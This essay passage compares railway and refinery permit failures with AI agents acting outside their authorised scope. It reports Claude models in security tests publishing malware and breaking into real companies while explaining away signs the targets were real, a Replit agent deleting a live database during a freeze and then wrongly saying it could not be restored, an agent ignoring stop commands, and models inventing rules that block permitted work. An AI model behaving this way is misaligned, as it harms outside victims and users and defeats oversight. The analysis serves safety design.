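The observation must also give a different result when the record is wrong. In 2018, four workers near Dundee were about two miles west of the station, but their line blockage was about two miles east of it. Railway mileages there count up from zero in both directions, so the mileage at the work site seemed to agree with the paperwork. The Bookham and Mickleham closures could be confused in a similar way, because one began at "860 diamond crossing" and the other at "860 points".

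By January 2025, before the Bookham near miss, Network Rail had developed an app that shows workers where they are entering the railway and lists the hazards recorded there. A phone's position does not depend on what a planner typed, so it is useful evidence if somebody compares it with the pack. The railway's rule book requires callers to give the location of the work, but it does not require the signaller to understand where the caller is in relation to the blockage. RAIB made no recommendation on this point. It reminded workers and signallers to communicate clearly and listen effectively. That seems a weak remedy, because the Morton Junction signaller repeated everything correctly.

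### Leaving the limits at Fishguard

Three agency workers were clearing vegetation beside a single-track line near Fishguard, in Wales, on 4 January 2024. Trains were still running, so the pack required everyone to stay at least two metres from the track if a site warden with no other duties was watching, or three metres without one. RAIB's *Near miss with a track worker near Fishguard, Pembrokeshire, 4 January 2024* (2024) describes how the leader, who had briefed the others on these limits, ended up on the track.

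One worker had signed up as site warden, but the leader sent them ahead to find the next strip of vegetation and lost sight of them. On hearing a train, the leader moved towards the line to look for the worker, stumbled and ended up standing on the track. The driver, travelling at 53 mph, sounded the horn and braked. The leader got clear with about two seconds to spare.

The leader knew the limit, so another check of the paperwork would not have kept them behind it. A fence might have, or a warden, whose only task is to watch for people straying. The rule book also requires leaders to stay with their group, and a leader who had done so would have had no reason to go looking for anybody.

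RAIB attributes the near miss to the leader straying outside the safe area, but the pack also had faults. It covered about four miles of railway and every site the team planned to visit that day, without assessing the risks of each site separately. It also omitted the limited clearance on a bridge about 60 metres from the gate. The rule of keeping two metres from the track was sound, but the pack sent the team to a strip of vegetation on the far side of that bridge, which they could not have reached on foot while following the rule.

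Workers can also leave the authorised limits without knowing it. RAIB's *Safety digest 05/2024* (2024) describes a near miss near Euxton Junction, where the leader misidentified which line the signaller had closed. A sign at one of the team's access points showed the layout correctly, but the leader did not recognise the mistake, and a briefing to the other team member did not reveal it.

### RAIB's view of the near misses

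Network Rail has largely stopped sending people to work on open lines with only a colleague to look out for trains. In RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), chief inspector Andrew Hall judges the newer practice of closing the line to be safer, and writes that the statistics support this. But this practice depends on workers knowing which lines are closed, when, and exactly where the team is. He names Bookham, Morton Junction, Chiltern Green, London Bridge and Millbrook as near misses that arose because people lacked that understanding. After Bookham, Network Rail told its staff that in one year there had been 17 significant irregularities in which people were in the wrong place or working on an open line and could have died.

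Hall argues that a string of near misses will ultimately lead to an accident, and that an absence of serious accidents is not necessarily a sign of safety. Suppose, for example, that there are 17 near misses a year and each has an independent 1-in-50 chance (an invented figure) of killing somebody. The chance of a year without a death would be 71 per cent, and the chance of three such years in a row would be more than a third. Managers therefore could not take three years without a death as proof that the system worked. The true number of near misses may also be higher, since Hall thinks they are probably under-reported.

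His example of such an accident is less certain, because RAIB is still investigating it. A train killed a track worker in Hertfordshire on 15 March 2026. According to RAIB's *Track worker struck by a train between Radlett Junction and Elstree & Borehamwood*, the worker was one of two people measuring the Down Fast line, and the train was on the adjacent Up Fast at about 110 mph. This looks like the same pattern, though the cause may prove different. Eight days earlier, a supervisor at Harpenden had a near miss on the way to put marker boards on two closed lines. RAIB's *Near miss with a track worker at Harpenden* places the train on a third line, beside the supervisor's access point.

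### Deer Park

The example of pipes A and B resembles an accident at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas. On 10 October 2024, contractors there unbolted a pipe full of hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas, after mistaking it for a similar but empty pipe five feet (1.5 metres) away. More than 27,000 pounds (12 tonnes) of gas escaped in about an hour. One of the two workers at the pipe died about 30 feet from it. The gas drifted into the next unit and killed another contractor, who was about 250 feet away and did not know about the job. Thirteen more people went to medical facilities for evaluation, and officials in two neighbouring cities told people to stay indoors. PEMEX put its losses at $12.3 million.

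The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports in *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) that PEMEX had shut down the refinery's Sulfur Unit for an overhaul. From 6 October, all the equipment in that unit was empty and isolated from the rest of the refinery, and contractors had been opening pipes there for days. On 10 October, PEMEX moved four of them to the neighbouring Amine Unit, where one of two identical processes, ARU6, was shut down and the other, ARU7, was running. PEMEX told their foreman and relied on him to tell the crew, but the message never reached them. One worker told investigators that he thought it was all part of the same shutdown. Several of PEMEX's own operators thought it was a bad idea to borrow crews from a shutdown for work on a live unit, because the rules were so different.

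The crew's permit covered the removal of 15 blinds, steel plates that close off a pipe at a flange (a bolted joint). Thirteen posed no risk of exposure to the toxic gas, and the workers needed only simple respirators for those. The last two did pose that risk, and the permit required the workers to breathe air from a hose while removing them. The permit also included a hold point, a step at which work must stop until a named person has checked or agreed. It read "Ops present for each break", meaning that a PEMEX operator had to be present each time the crew first opened a pipe.

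That morning an operator showed the crew round and checked in front of them that the pipes at the first 13 blinds had no pressure. He left the other two unchecked because he expected to be there when the crew opened them. He watched the crew remove 12 blinds and then left to do other work. At about 3.30 pm he briefed his replacement and went home. The foreman had understood that the operator only needed to be there for the first break of the morning, and that he himself had verbal permission to carry on. The operator told CSB that he had asked the foreman to call an operator before opening the last two blinds.

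The crew also had trouble finding the right flange, at Blind 407, some 25 feet above the ground. PEMEX's drawing showed it on a piece of pipe connected to nothing, next to another blind that was actually several yards away. An operator would normally have hung a tag on the blind, but this one was hard to reach, so the tag was hung on a railing above, where the two workers did not see it. Neither pipe had a label, contrary to PEMEX's policy.

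The workers fell back on a cue they knew from the Sulfur Unit, where a red clamp over the bolts marked a flange with a blind in it. The night shift had put the same clamps on ARU6 when they installed the blinds, although nobody had asked them to, and the day crew had been using them to find the blinds. When the workers saw a clamp on the ARU7 flange, they started to unbolt the flange. The same contractor had worked on ARU7 the week before, which may be how the clamp got there. The clamps had been a fairly good guide until then, but PEMEX never meant them to identify equipment in this unit, so nobody was responsible for checking that none were in the wrong place.

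Better evidence was close by, as the plate on the ARU7 pipe was visibly in the open position. The surviving worker could read such positions correctly when CSB later showed him photographs, but at the time he was looking for clamps. The correct flange also had a handwritten mark from when the night shift fitted the blind, but nobody had to erase these marks after a job. An operator asked investigators how anyone could tell them apart "when all the flanges already have Xs and Os".

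The workers also could not smell the gas because they were breathing supplied air, and PEMEX's policy had let them take off their personal gas detectors. They kept loosening bolts after the leak began. A minute before the flange burst open, monitors about 100 feet away detected the gas. Safety technicians there tried to radio the operators and got no answer.

The permit recorded that somebody had reviewed and managed any conflict with nearby work, which would have included the contractor downwind. Nobody had completed the form for that review, and one operator told CSB that people probably often ticked the box without thinking. On this point, the permit did describe the wrong condition, because it recorded a precaution that PEMEX had not taken. CSB suggests that a real review could have led PEMEX to delay the job until the overhaul finished or fewer people were nearby.

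### Checking the equipment instead of the paper

In May 2025, two workers at Olin's chemical plant in Freeport, Texas, had a permit to open a safety disc on a pipe that was supposed to be empty. The operations team had mistakenly emptied and tagged the pipework around an identical disc instead. The workers opened the disc on their permit, which held liquid chlorine at 100 pounds per square inch. About 8,000 pounds of chlorine escaped and seriously injured an employee. Nobody had walked to the site with the workers beforehand, and they had not signed the tag. If they had gone to sign it, they would have found it on the other disc.

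PEMEX already had a better method for jobs that involved cutting a pipe. The workers put tape where they thought the cut should go, and both they and an operator signed the tape during a joint visit. This let the operator see exactly what the workers intended to do and object before they did it. The procedure did not cover opening flanges, and CSB thinks it might have prevented the accident if it had.

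PEMEX has since adopted a similar practice. The operator in charge of the equipment must hang a tag on each blind, and both that operator and the worker who will remove the blind must sign the tag before PEMEX issues the permit. If another worker takes over, that worker must sign too. The company also requires both the worker and the foreman to attend the walk-round before jobs like this one, and uses signs and flags to mark live areas.

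These changes satisfied CSB on the marking of blinds, so it made no recommendation to PEMEX about that. It asked the company to label the pipes in both processes, to brief every worker who moves into or out of a shut-down unit, and to set up a system, with regular audits, to make sure practice follows procedures. In a fourth recommendation, it asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines for marking equipment before anyone opens it. CSB could find no such standard for refineries and chemical plants.

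The evidence that marking works comes mainly from surgery, where operating on the wrong side of a patient is a similar mistake. CSB cites a programme in which surgeons mark the site with a consistent sign and staff confirm it with the patient where possible. Hospitals that adopted it had 46 per cent fewer cases with a recognisable risk of wrong-site surgery at the scheduling stage, and 51 per cent fewer in the operating room. These results are encouraging, but they count risky cases rather than wrong-site operations, and they come from hospitals that chose to take part. CSB also cites a US government claim that people who ring a national number to have buried pipes marked before digging have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding harm, but this is hard to interpret without the figure for people who don't ring.

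### Hold points that hold

Nobody at Bookham seems to have doubted that the tunnel was closed, and the Deer Park crew believed they had the right flange. An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure would have gone ahead in both cases. A hold point is useful here because it stops workers even when they are confident.

The hold point at Deer Park was a line of text, and it failed because the operator and the foreman understood it differently. The CSB advises that hold points be unambiguous and make clear who is responsible for what. An instruction such as "Do not loosen any bolt at Blind 407 until the operator has signed here" would have been harder to misread, but it would still have relied on the crew to read and obey it.

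A physical hold point does not rely on this. The crew's tools fitted both flanges, so they could open more than they were authorised to, just as AI agents often have access beyond their authorised work. In the Sulfur Unit, operators locked the red clamps shut, so a crew could not get at the bolts without somebody who had a key. A locked clamp on the live ARU7 flange would have had the same effect, but a lock on the ARU6 flange would not have protected the ARU7 one. The refinery could not lock every live flange, but it could lock the ones that look just like the flange a crew is about to open. It could also have withheld the breathing air until an operator arrived, since the crew had to collect that equipment before starting on the last two blinds.

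The railway has a comparable device that a worker attaches to the track so that the signalling system registers a train there and keeps others out. It protects wherever the worker puts it, so an error in the pack would not matter. It did not suit the Bookham job because the team was moving from one end of the tunnel to the other and gave up the blockage in between. RAIB identified one other extra protection, disconnecting a signal, but that would potentially have needed more staff and another pack. A planner who believed the job was at Mickleham might well have chosen a signal there.

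### The cost of narrower permits

PEMEX's rules already required separate permits for jobs with different hazards. CSB concludes that a separate permit for the last two blinds would have prompted a new inspection and probably brought an operator to the flange. This seems right, as the operator had deliberately left those two pipes for a later check. The permit would have worked much like a clear hold point. The actual inspection took place hours earlier and covered 15 blinds.

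But narrower permits mean more permits to write and check. The Bookham leader had two packs of about 40 pages each for one day's work. RAIB found that the size and number of packs can turn checks into a formality. The planning software let planners and leaders discuss a pack, but the planner didn't use this function because of the number of plans and emails it involved. Splitting the work can also hide connections between jobs, as when Piper Alpha's separate permits for a pump and its valve did not refer to each other.

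PEMEX's rule lets jobs share a permit only if the same worker does them on the same piece of equipment, with the same isolation, hazards and safeguards. Applied strictly, the rule might have required more than two permits at Deer Park, because the 15 blinds were on different equipment. Separating only the two dangerous blinds from the rest, as CSB suggests, seems a sensible compromise. By the same reasoning, one pack could cover several sites near Fishguard, with a separate entry for any site that had its own hazard, such as the narrow bridge.

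Network Rail staff disagree about whether their process is sound but badly followed or impossible with current staffing. RAIB asked the company to find out whether planners and leaders can really produce packs together, whether those who check packs have enough time, and how well packs highlight important safety information. It also recommended a review of how staff move information from other systems into the planning software. In December 2025 Network Rail reworded its standard to make it more explicit that planners must work with the leader who will do the job. The old wording already required planners and leaders to create packs together, so the change may not achieve much unless they are given time to do so.

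RAIB's remaining recommendation was to make better use of the data in the planning software. Network Rail could not tell investigators how many packs leaders typically reject, although the software holds this information. If leaders almost never reject one, splitting the packs further would probably add paperwork without catching many more errors.

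## AI agents given a false or incomplete picture of their limits

The team leader's paperwork at Bookham named the wrong tunnel, but the telephone beside the track showed the right name. A software agent has far fewer cues to check against, because it learns where it may work almost entirely from text, much of it written by people with no authority to give it permission.

### How a software agent learns its limits

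The company that deploys an agent writes system instructions, which apply to the whole job, and a user then asks for something specific. The agent also gets tool descriptions that explain what each command does. It finds everything else as it works, in files, web pages, error messages and replies from other programs.

These texts carry different authority. The company can give permission, and so can the user, within the company's limits. A tool description only explains what is possible. If it says that a command deletes records, an agent can't learn from it whether the current job calls for deleting them. Similarly, finding a password in a file does not mean the agent is allowed to use it.

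An agent's access comes from the accounts, keys and network connections that engineers set up, often before anyone thought of the task. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to archive last year's invoices. The agent can also open the payroll folder, where it finds an administrator's password. Its access already exceeded its authorised scope, and the password extends that access further, though the manager's request hasn't changed.

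A briefing can limit an agent's work by giving it a rule ("use only the invoices folder") or by describing its access ("you can't reach payroll"). The description works as well as the rule while it is true. If it is false, the agent can reach payroll and hasn't been told to stay out.

### Four incidents in one set of tests

Anthropic gave its models a false description of this kind in four incidents, which it disclosed in July and September 2026. It began looking for break-ins by its own models after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in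 six of those runs. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

The review used AI agents to search the transcripts, and it missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found another set from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's longer assessment that September reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

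Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate may be higher when an agent is both connected and stuck, as it was in most of the seven. The total covers every run in which Claude might have got online, and Anthropic doesn't say how many met both conditions. When the company later simulated an exercise that had no solution within its stated scope, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs.

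All four incidents took place in environments built by the same outside company, Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model plays a part in a fictional scenario and has to break into a target computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The models ran without the safeguards that block misuse in Anthropic's released products, because the tests measure what the underlying model can do.

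Anthropic stated in every prompt that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. No prompt named the systems in scope or limited where the model could search for the flag. The false statement made this omission look harmless, because everything an agent can reach in a sealed simulation is part of the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Why it looked beyond its target | What it took the outside systems for | How the run ended |
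|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had accidentally made the target unreachable and could not quit | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It could not get the flag from the intended target | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It chose a plan that relied on a public software registry | Parts of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
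| Internal research model | 1 | The target shut down after 24 hours | Parts of a replica internet, and later a real company | It stopped its attack unprompted |

The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into that firm's live database. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. The early Opus 4.6 read one person's private information. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

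### How the models interpreted the evidence

Mythos 5 got online early in its run and soon noted that the registry's defences against automated sign-ups smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July report, it cited its failure to recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates, although these issuers were genuine. It also cited the systems' clocks, which showed the year 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

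Plenty of evidence suggested that the internet was real. The model needed an email address to open an account on the registry and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to buy a phone number. Few test designers would include those steps in an exercise. When security scanners began installing the package, the model assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

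The misinformed agent in the corridor would have recovered if it had doubted its briefing a little, because each failure to find the goal would then have been evidence that the briefing was wrong. But a model that takes every sign that its surroundings are real as the mark of a very good simulation can see hundreds of these signs without changing its answer. Mythos 5 did something close to this when it found a number of genuine web addresses and called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

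Test designers do add realistic details, so it was reasonable for the model to discount them somewhat. Anthropic tested whether it had discounted them too much by showing each result from the run, without the run's history, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so only three times, or about 1 per cent. It could evidently recognise the clues, but the history of the run changed how it interpreted them.

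The internal research model investigated more carefully. After its target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) trying to work out whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then scanned the machines around its old target, assumed they belonged to other competitors, and broke into one company's system. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

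Opus 4.7 also recognised that it had reached a real company, and kept going. The company had almost the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network, and the model treated both facts as permission. When researchers interrupted replays of the run to question it, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover this.

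The model that stopped and the model that continued had both worked out that their targets were real, but the research model treated a real company as outside its task, while Opus 4.7 treated one as an unexpected part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this difference by editing the Opus 4.7 transcript at the point where the model found the company. With the original transcript, the model went on to interact with the company's site about 69 per cent of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate at 67 per cent. A banner prohibiting access cut it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those interactions were read-only. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

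In July Anthropic took the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. Later replays suggest that the decision was lucky. When researchers restarted the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If instead a model that has explained away one clue tends to explain away the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

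### Nobody to ask

The agents had no evident way to ask a person a question. In all the transcripts that Anthropic analysed in depth, the model alternated between reasoning and action with no human turns. The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, argues that Claude should have realised where it was and alerted Anthropic. The first criticism is fair, but an alert would have needed somebody to read it, and in some cases nobody noticed the attacks until months later.

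The early Opus 4.6 had a command for aborting its task. When it realised that its target was unreachable, it tried the command, which failed because of a fault in Anthropic's own test software. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine. This is the clearest case of an agent trying to do the right thing with a command that didn't work. The fault doesn't excuse the break-in, since the model could have stopped acting without the command.

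In replays, Anthropic then told the research model that it could end the task without losing marks if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where its target shut down, the model quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. The offer helped more before the model had built a theory that let it carry on. Quitting is cruder than asking, because it abandons the job, but someone who read the model's reason would at least learn that the target was down.

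Training may also have made Mythos 5 less inclined to stop. Anthropic trained one version with early exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained another without these exercises and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. Because the versions differed in both respects, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

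### Briefing, judgement or containment

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic misinformed its models and they acted on that information. The company leaned towards this explanation in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. Public radio station BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) similarly attributed the hacks to human error. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos described the January model as "fundamentally confused about what is happening".

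This explanation fits the research model best. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, the model backed off in every replay. It never backed off when the inserted statement was that the situation was simulated. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 only in part, because that model correctly identified the company as real. Its error was about what it was permitted to do, which the briefing did not cover. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, although it assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise.

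The false-belief explanation is weakest for Mythos 5. Researchers replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing its package, adding signs that the registry was real. The share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. If a false belief had been the whole cause, these signs should have changed its actions too. A more explicit cue, a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet, stopped it from using the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish.

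In one replay, researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. Across similar exchanges, it retreated from its admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7 per cent. Even a 5 per cent chance that the target was real was reason enough to check before going ahead.

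In September Anthropic therefore revised its view and identified two failures in the models themselves. They reasoned with bias, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier confidence about what Claude had believed, because it had relied on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model, and the tools that look inside models gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down. The replays are better evidence because they compare actions under different conditions, but they start from transcripts in which the model was already partway through its course of action.

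A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is also evidence against blaming the false briefing alone. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, so an accidental connection can't explain what the model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

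The third explanation is that the infrastructure failed. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, had described the OpenAI breach as more about containment than about an attacker, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been sealed as intended. A closed connection would have stopped every model, careful or reckless. But all the models had an open connection, so it can't explain why one stopped and the others carried on.

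Anthropic started several models from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan and counted how often each declined to take the next step. Mythos 5 itself declined about 23 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent and Opus 5 every time. All the models had the same history and the same false briefing, so these differences are hard to explain without some difference in judgement. But the newer models weren't better everywhere, and a model that does well on one transcript may do badly on another. At the point where the research model began engaging its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Opus 4.6 held back about 85 per cent of the time.

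The model's judgement seems to best explain why the Mythos 5 incident was so severe, while an incomplete briefing explains more of what Opus 4.7 did. The open internet connection made all four incidents possible, but blaming it alone would be a mistake because the next agent may have a legitimate reason to be online. METR is conducting an independent investigation, which matters because Anthropic has so far been the main judge of its own models and test arrangements.

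### The Replit deletion

The models in the Anthropic tests had not been told where to stop, but the agent in a better-known accident had. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it himself.

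Lemkin's public posts, written as events unfolded, suggest no dispute about what the freeze meant. But the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation and did not change the agent's access. The agent could still wipe the live database using the same account it used to read it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

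The reasons for the Replit agent's decision remain unclear because nobody replayed it hundreds of times. Agents can also lose a correct instruction during a long task. A freeze that removed the agent's write access to the database, the software equivalent of a locked clamp on the live flange at Deer Park, would have worked whatever the reason for the decision.

### Telling the agent where to stop

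Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope and where the network boundaries lie. Testers should also phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that there is no internet access. An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, and an agent that finds itself online will know that it has reached something forbidden.

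The replays support this advice. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once 90 per cent of the time, though the effect faded within a few turns. The operator's note to Opus 4.7 worked every time. But both messages arrived just before the decision, and an instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run may have much less effect. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

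### Matching access to the task

Least privilege is the rule that an account should have only the access its task requires. An agent designing a new screen for Lemkin's application needs a copy of the database with invented records, not the live one. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access (permission that remains in place whether or not anyone is using it) to its models' internal data or to customer data.

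Least privilege is hard to apply because someone has to predict what the task will need. The gap remains if the prediction is too generous, but the agent gets stuck if it is too restrictive, and most of the agents in Anthropic's incidents went looking elsewhere after getting stuck. Least privilege also can't separate good and bad uses of the same permission. For example, an agent that needs permission to delete duplicate customer records can use it to delete other customer records too.

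The rule also does not cover access that an agent gains while working. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it had found inside the exercise. Newer models use what they find this way less often, at least in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated space for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

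That large improvement depends on the test. In another set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5.1 made no attempt to cross the boundary. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. An engineer deciding what to leave accessible to an agent would be unwise to rely on the 3.1 per cent figure.

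### Blocking the network by default

Anthropic now wants cybersecurity tests to run without internet access unless there is a reason for it. The only connection out of the test environment should lead to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the environment. This arrangement keeps other routes closed until an engineer opens one, so safety no longer depends on somebody remembering to close them.

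A network block can fail. According to BTPM, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a flaw that the company had not known about. Many ordinary agents also need the network to do their jobs. A programming agent may have to download packages from PyPI, and putting PyPI on a list of approved addresses would not by itself stop the agent from publishing there. The block has to distinguish between downloading and publishing, which takes more work to set up and more knowledge of the job.

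Real-time monitoring can catch some of what gets past the block. Anthropic has built a monitor that stops an action before it runs if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, then ends the task and alerts a person. The company also tested several existing monitors on the old transcripts, with uneven results. One that reviews transcripts after the event flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. A monitor that reads the agent's own account is like the Bookham signaller, who was comparing two copies of one record.

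### Checking the environment before work starts

Before the July review, nobody had checked the prompt's claim against the actual network. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to have the model try to get out, preferably inside a second sandbox, under close supervision and with orders to report if it succeeds. Like the walk to the pipe before a permit comes into force, these checks have the merit of examining the equipment instead of the paperwork.

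Testers also have to confirm that the exercise is solvable, which would have exposed a target that was down from the start. This check would not have helped the early Opus 4.6, which cut off its own target during the run, or the research model, whose target was working when it began. Because an environment can stop matching its briefing during runs this long, someone should repeat the check when something important changes, such as the loss of a target, and the task should pause until they have.

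### Permissions that expire

A password that never expires can still work after several projects have ended and nobody remembers why it exists. An expiring permission stops working when the task ends or after a fixed time, unless someone renews it. The railway's line blockages work this way. For a software agent, expiry limits the damage from a forgotten key, but it does little to prevent harm while the permission is valid. The runs in Anthropic's incidents were long enough for an agent to do a lot of harm before a permission expired.

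Expiry can also cause trouble if it removes the means of doing a task without ending the task. The research model's target shut down on schedule after 24 hours, but the model still had instructions to find the flag. It went looking for its target and found other people's computers. The task should have ended when the target shut down, or the model should at least have been told that the time was up.

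Stricter limits also have drawbacks. In November 2026 an Anthropic representative, Edwin Arbus, said that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses actions it is allowed to take. The Russian-language news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's own tests. On open-ended research problems of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of sessions. In programming tests it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of sessions, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1. An agent that invents a limit misunderstands its scope as much as an agent that overlooks a real limit, but the person waiting for the result is more likely to notice the invented limit. Anthropic found that changing the instructions and the software around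 the agent could reduce these early stops.

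## How agents lose instructions during long work

The models in Anthropic's tests started with a wrong or incomplete briefing. An agent can also start with a correct instruction and lose it when software shortens the agent's history or when the agent passes part of the job to another agent.

### The context window and its summaries

A language model retains nothing between steps, so the surrounding software sends it the whole history each time, including the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies and all tool output. This history has to fit in the context window. An agent tidying a mailbox has to read the emails, and a few hundred of them can total more than 100,000 tokens, while an instruction such as "Don't delete anything yet" takes up fewer than ten.

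When the context window is nearly full, the software makes room by context compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the history. Some software keeps part of the original text. For example, one method in the testing tools that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes replaces the conversation but keeps the system instructions and the input messages. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that compaction shrank histories of about 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860. Histories a tenth as long produced summaries of nearly the same length, so a longer session loses a larger share of its contents.

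Summaries usually keep the goal of a job because almost every step refers to it. A summariser that missed the user's request could still infer from the list of emails read and sorted that the user wanted the mailbox tidied. It could not infer a prohibition this way, because an agent that obeys one has no action to report. Summarising prompts also list objectives, progress and next steps as the things to include, and a rule from the first message is none of these. The resulting summary resembles the incomplete log at Texas City, except that the incoming worker is the same agent and does not know that anything is missing.

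### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, while it was working in her mailbox. The agent ran on a Mac mini and took instructions by chat message. She had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot on his weblog.

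*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. If she is right, the trial could not have revealed this problem, because it only tested whether the agent obeyed an instruction that was still in its context.

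At 6.00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept running commands, including one it had labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

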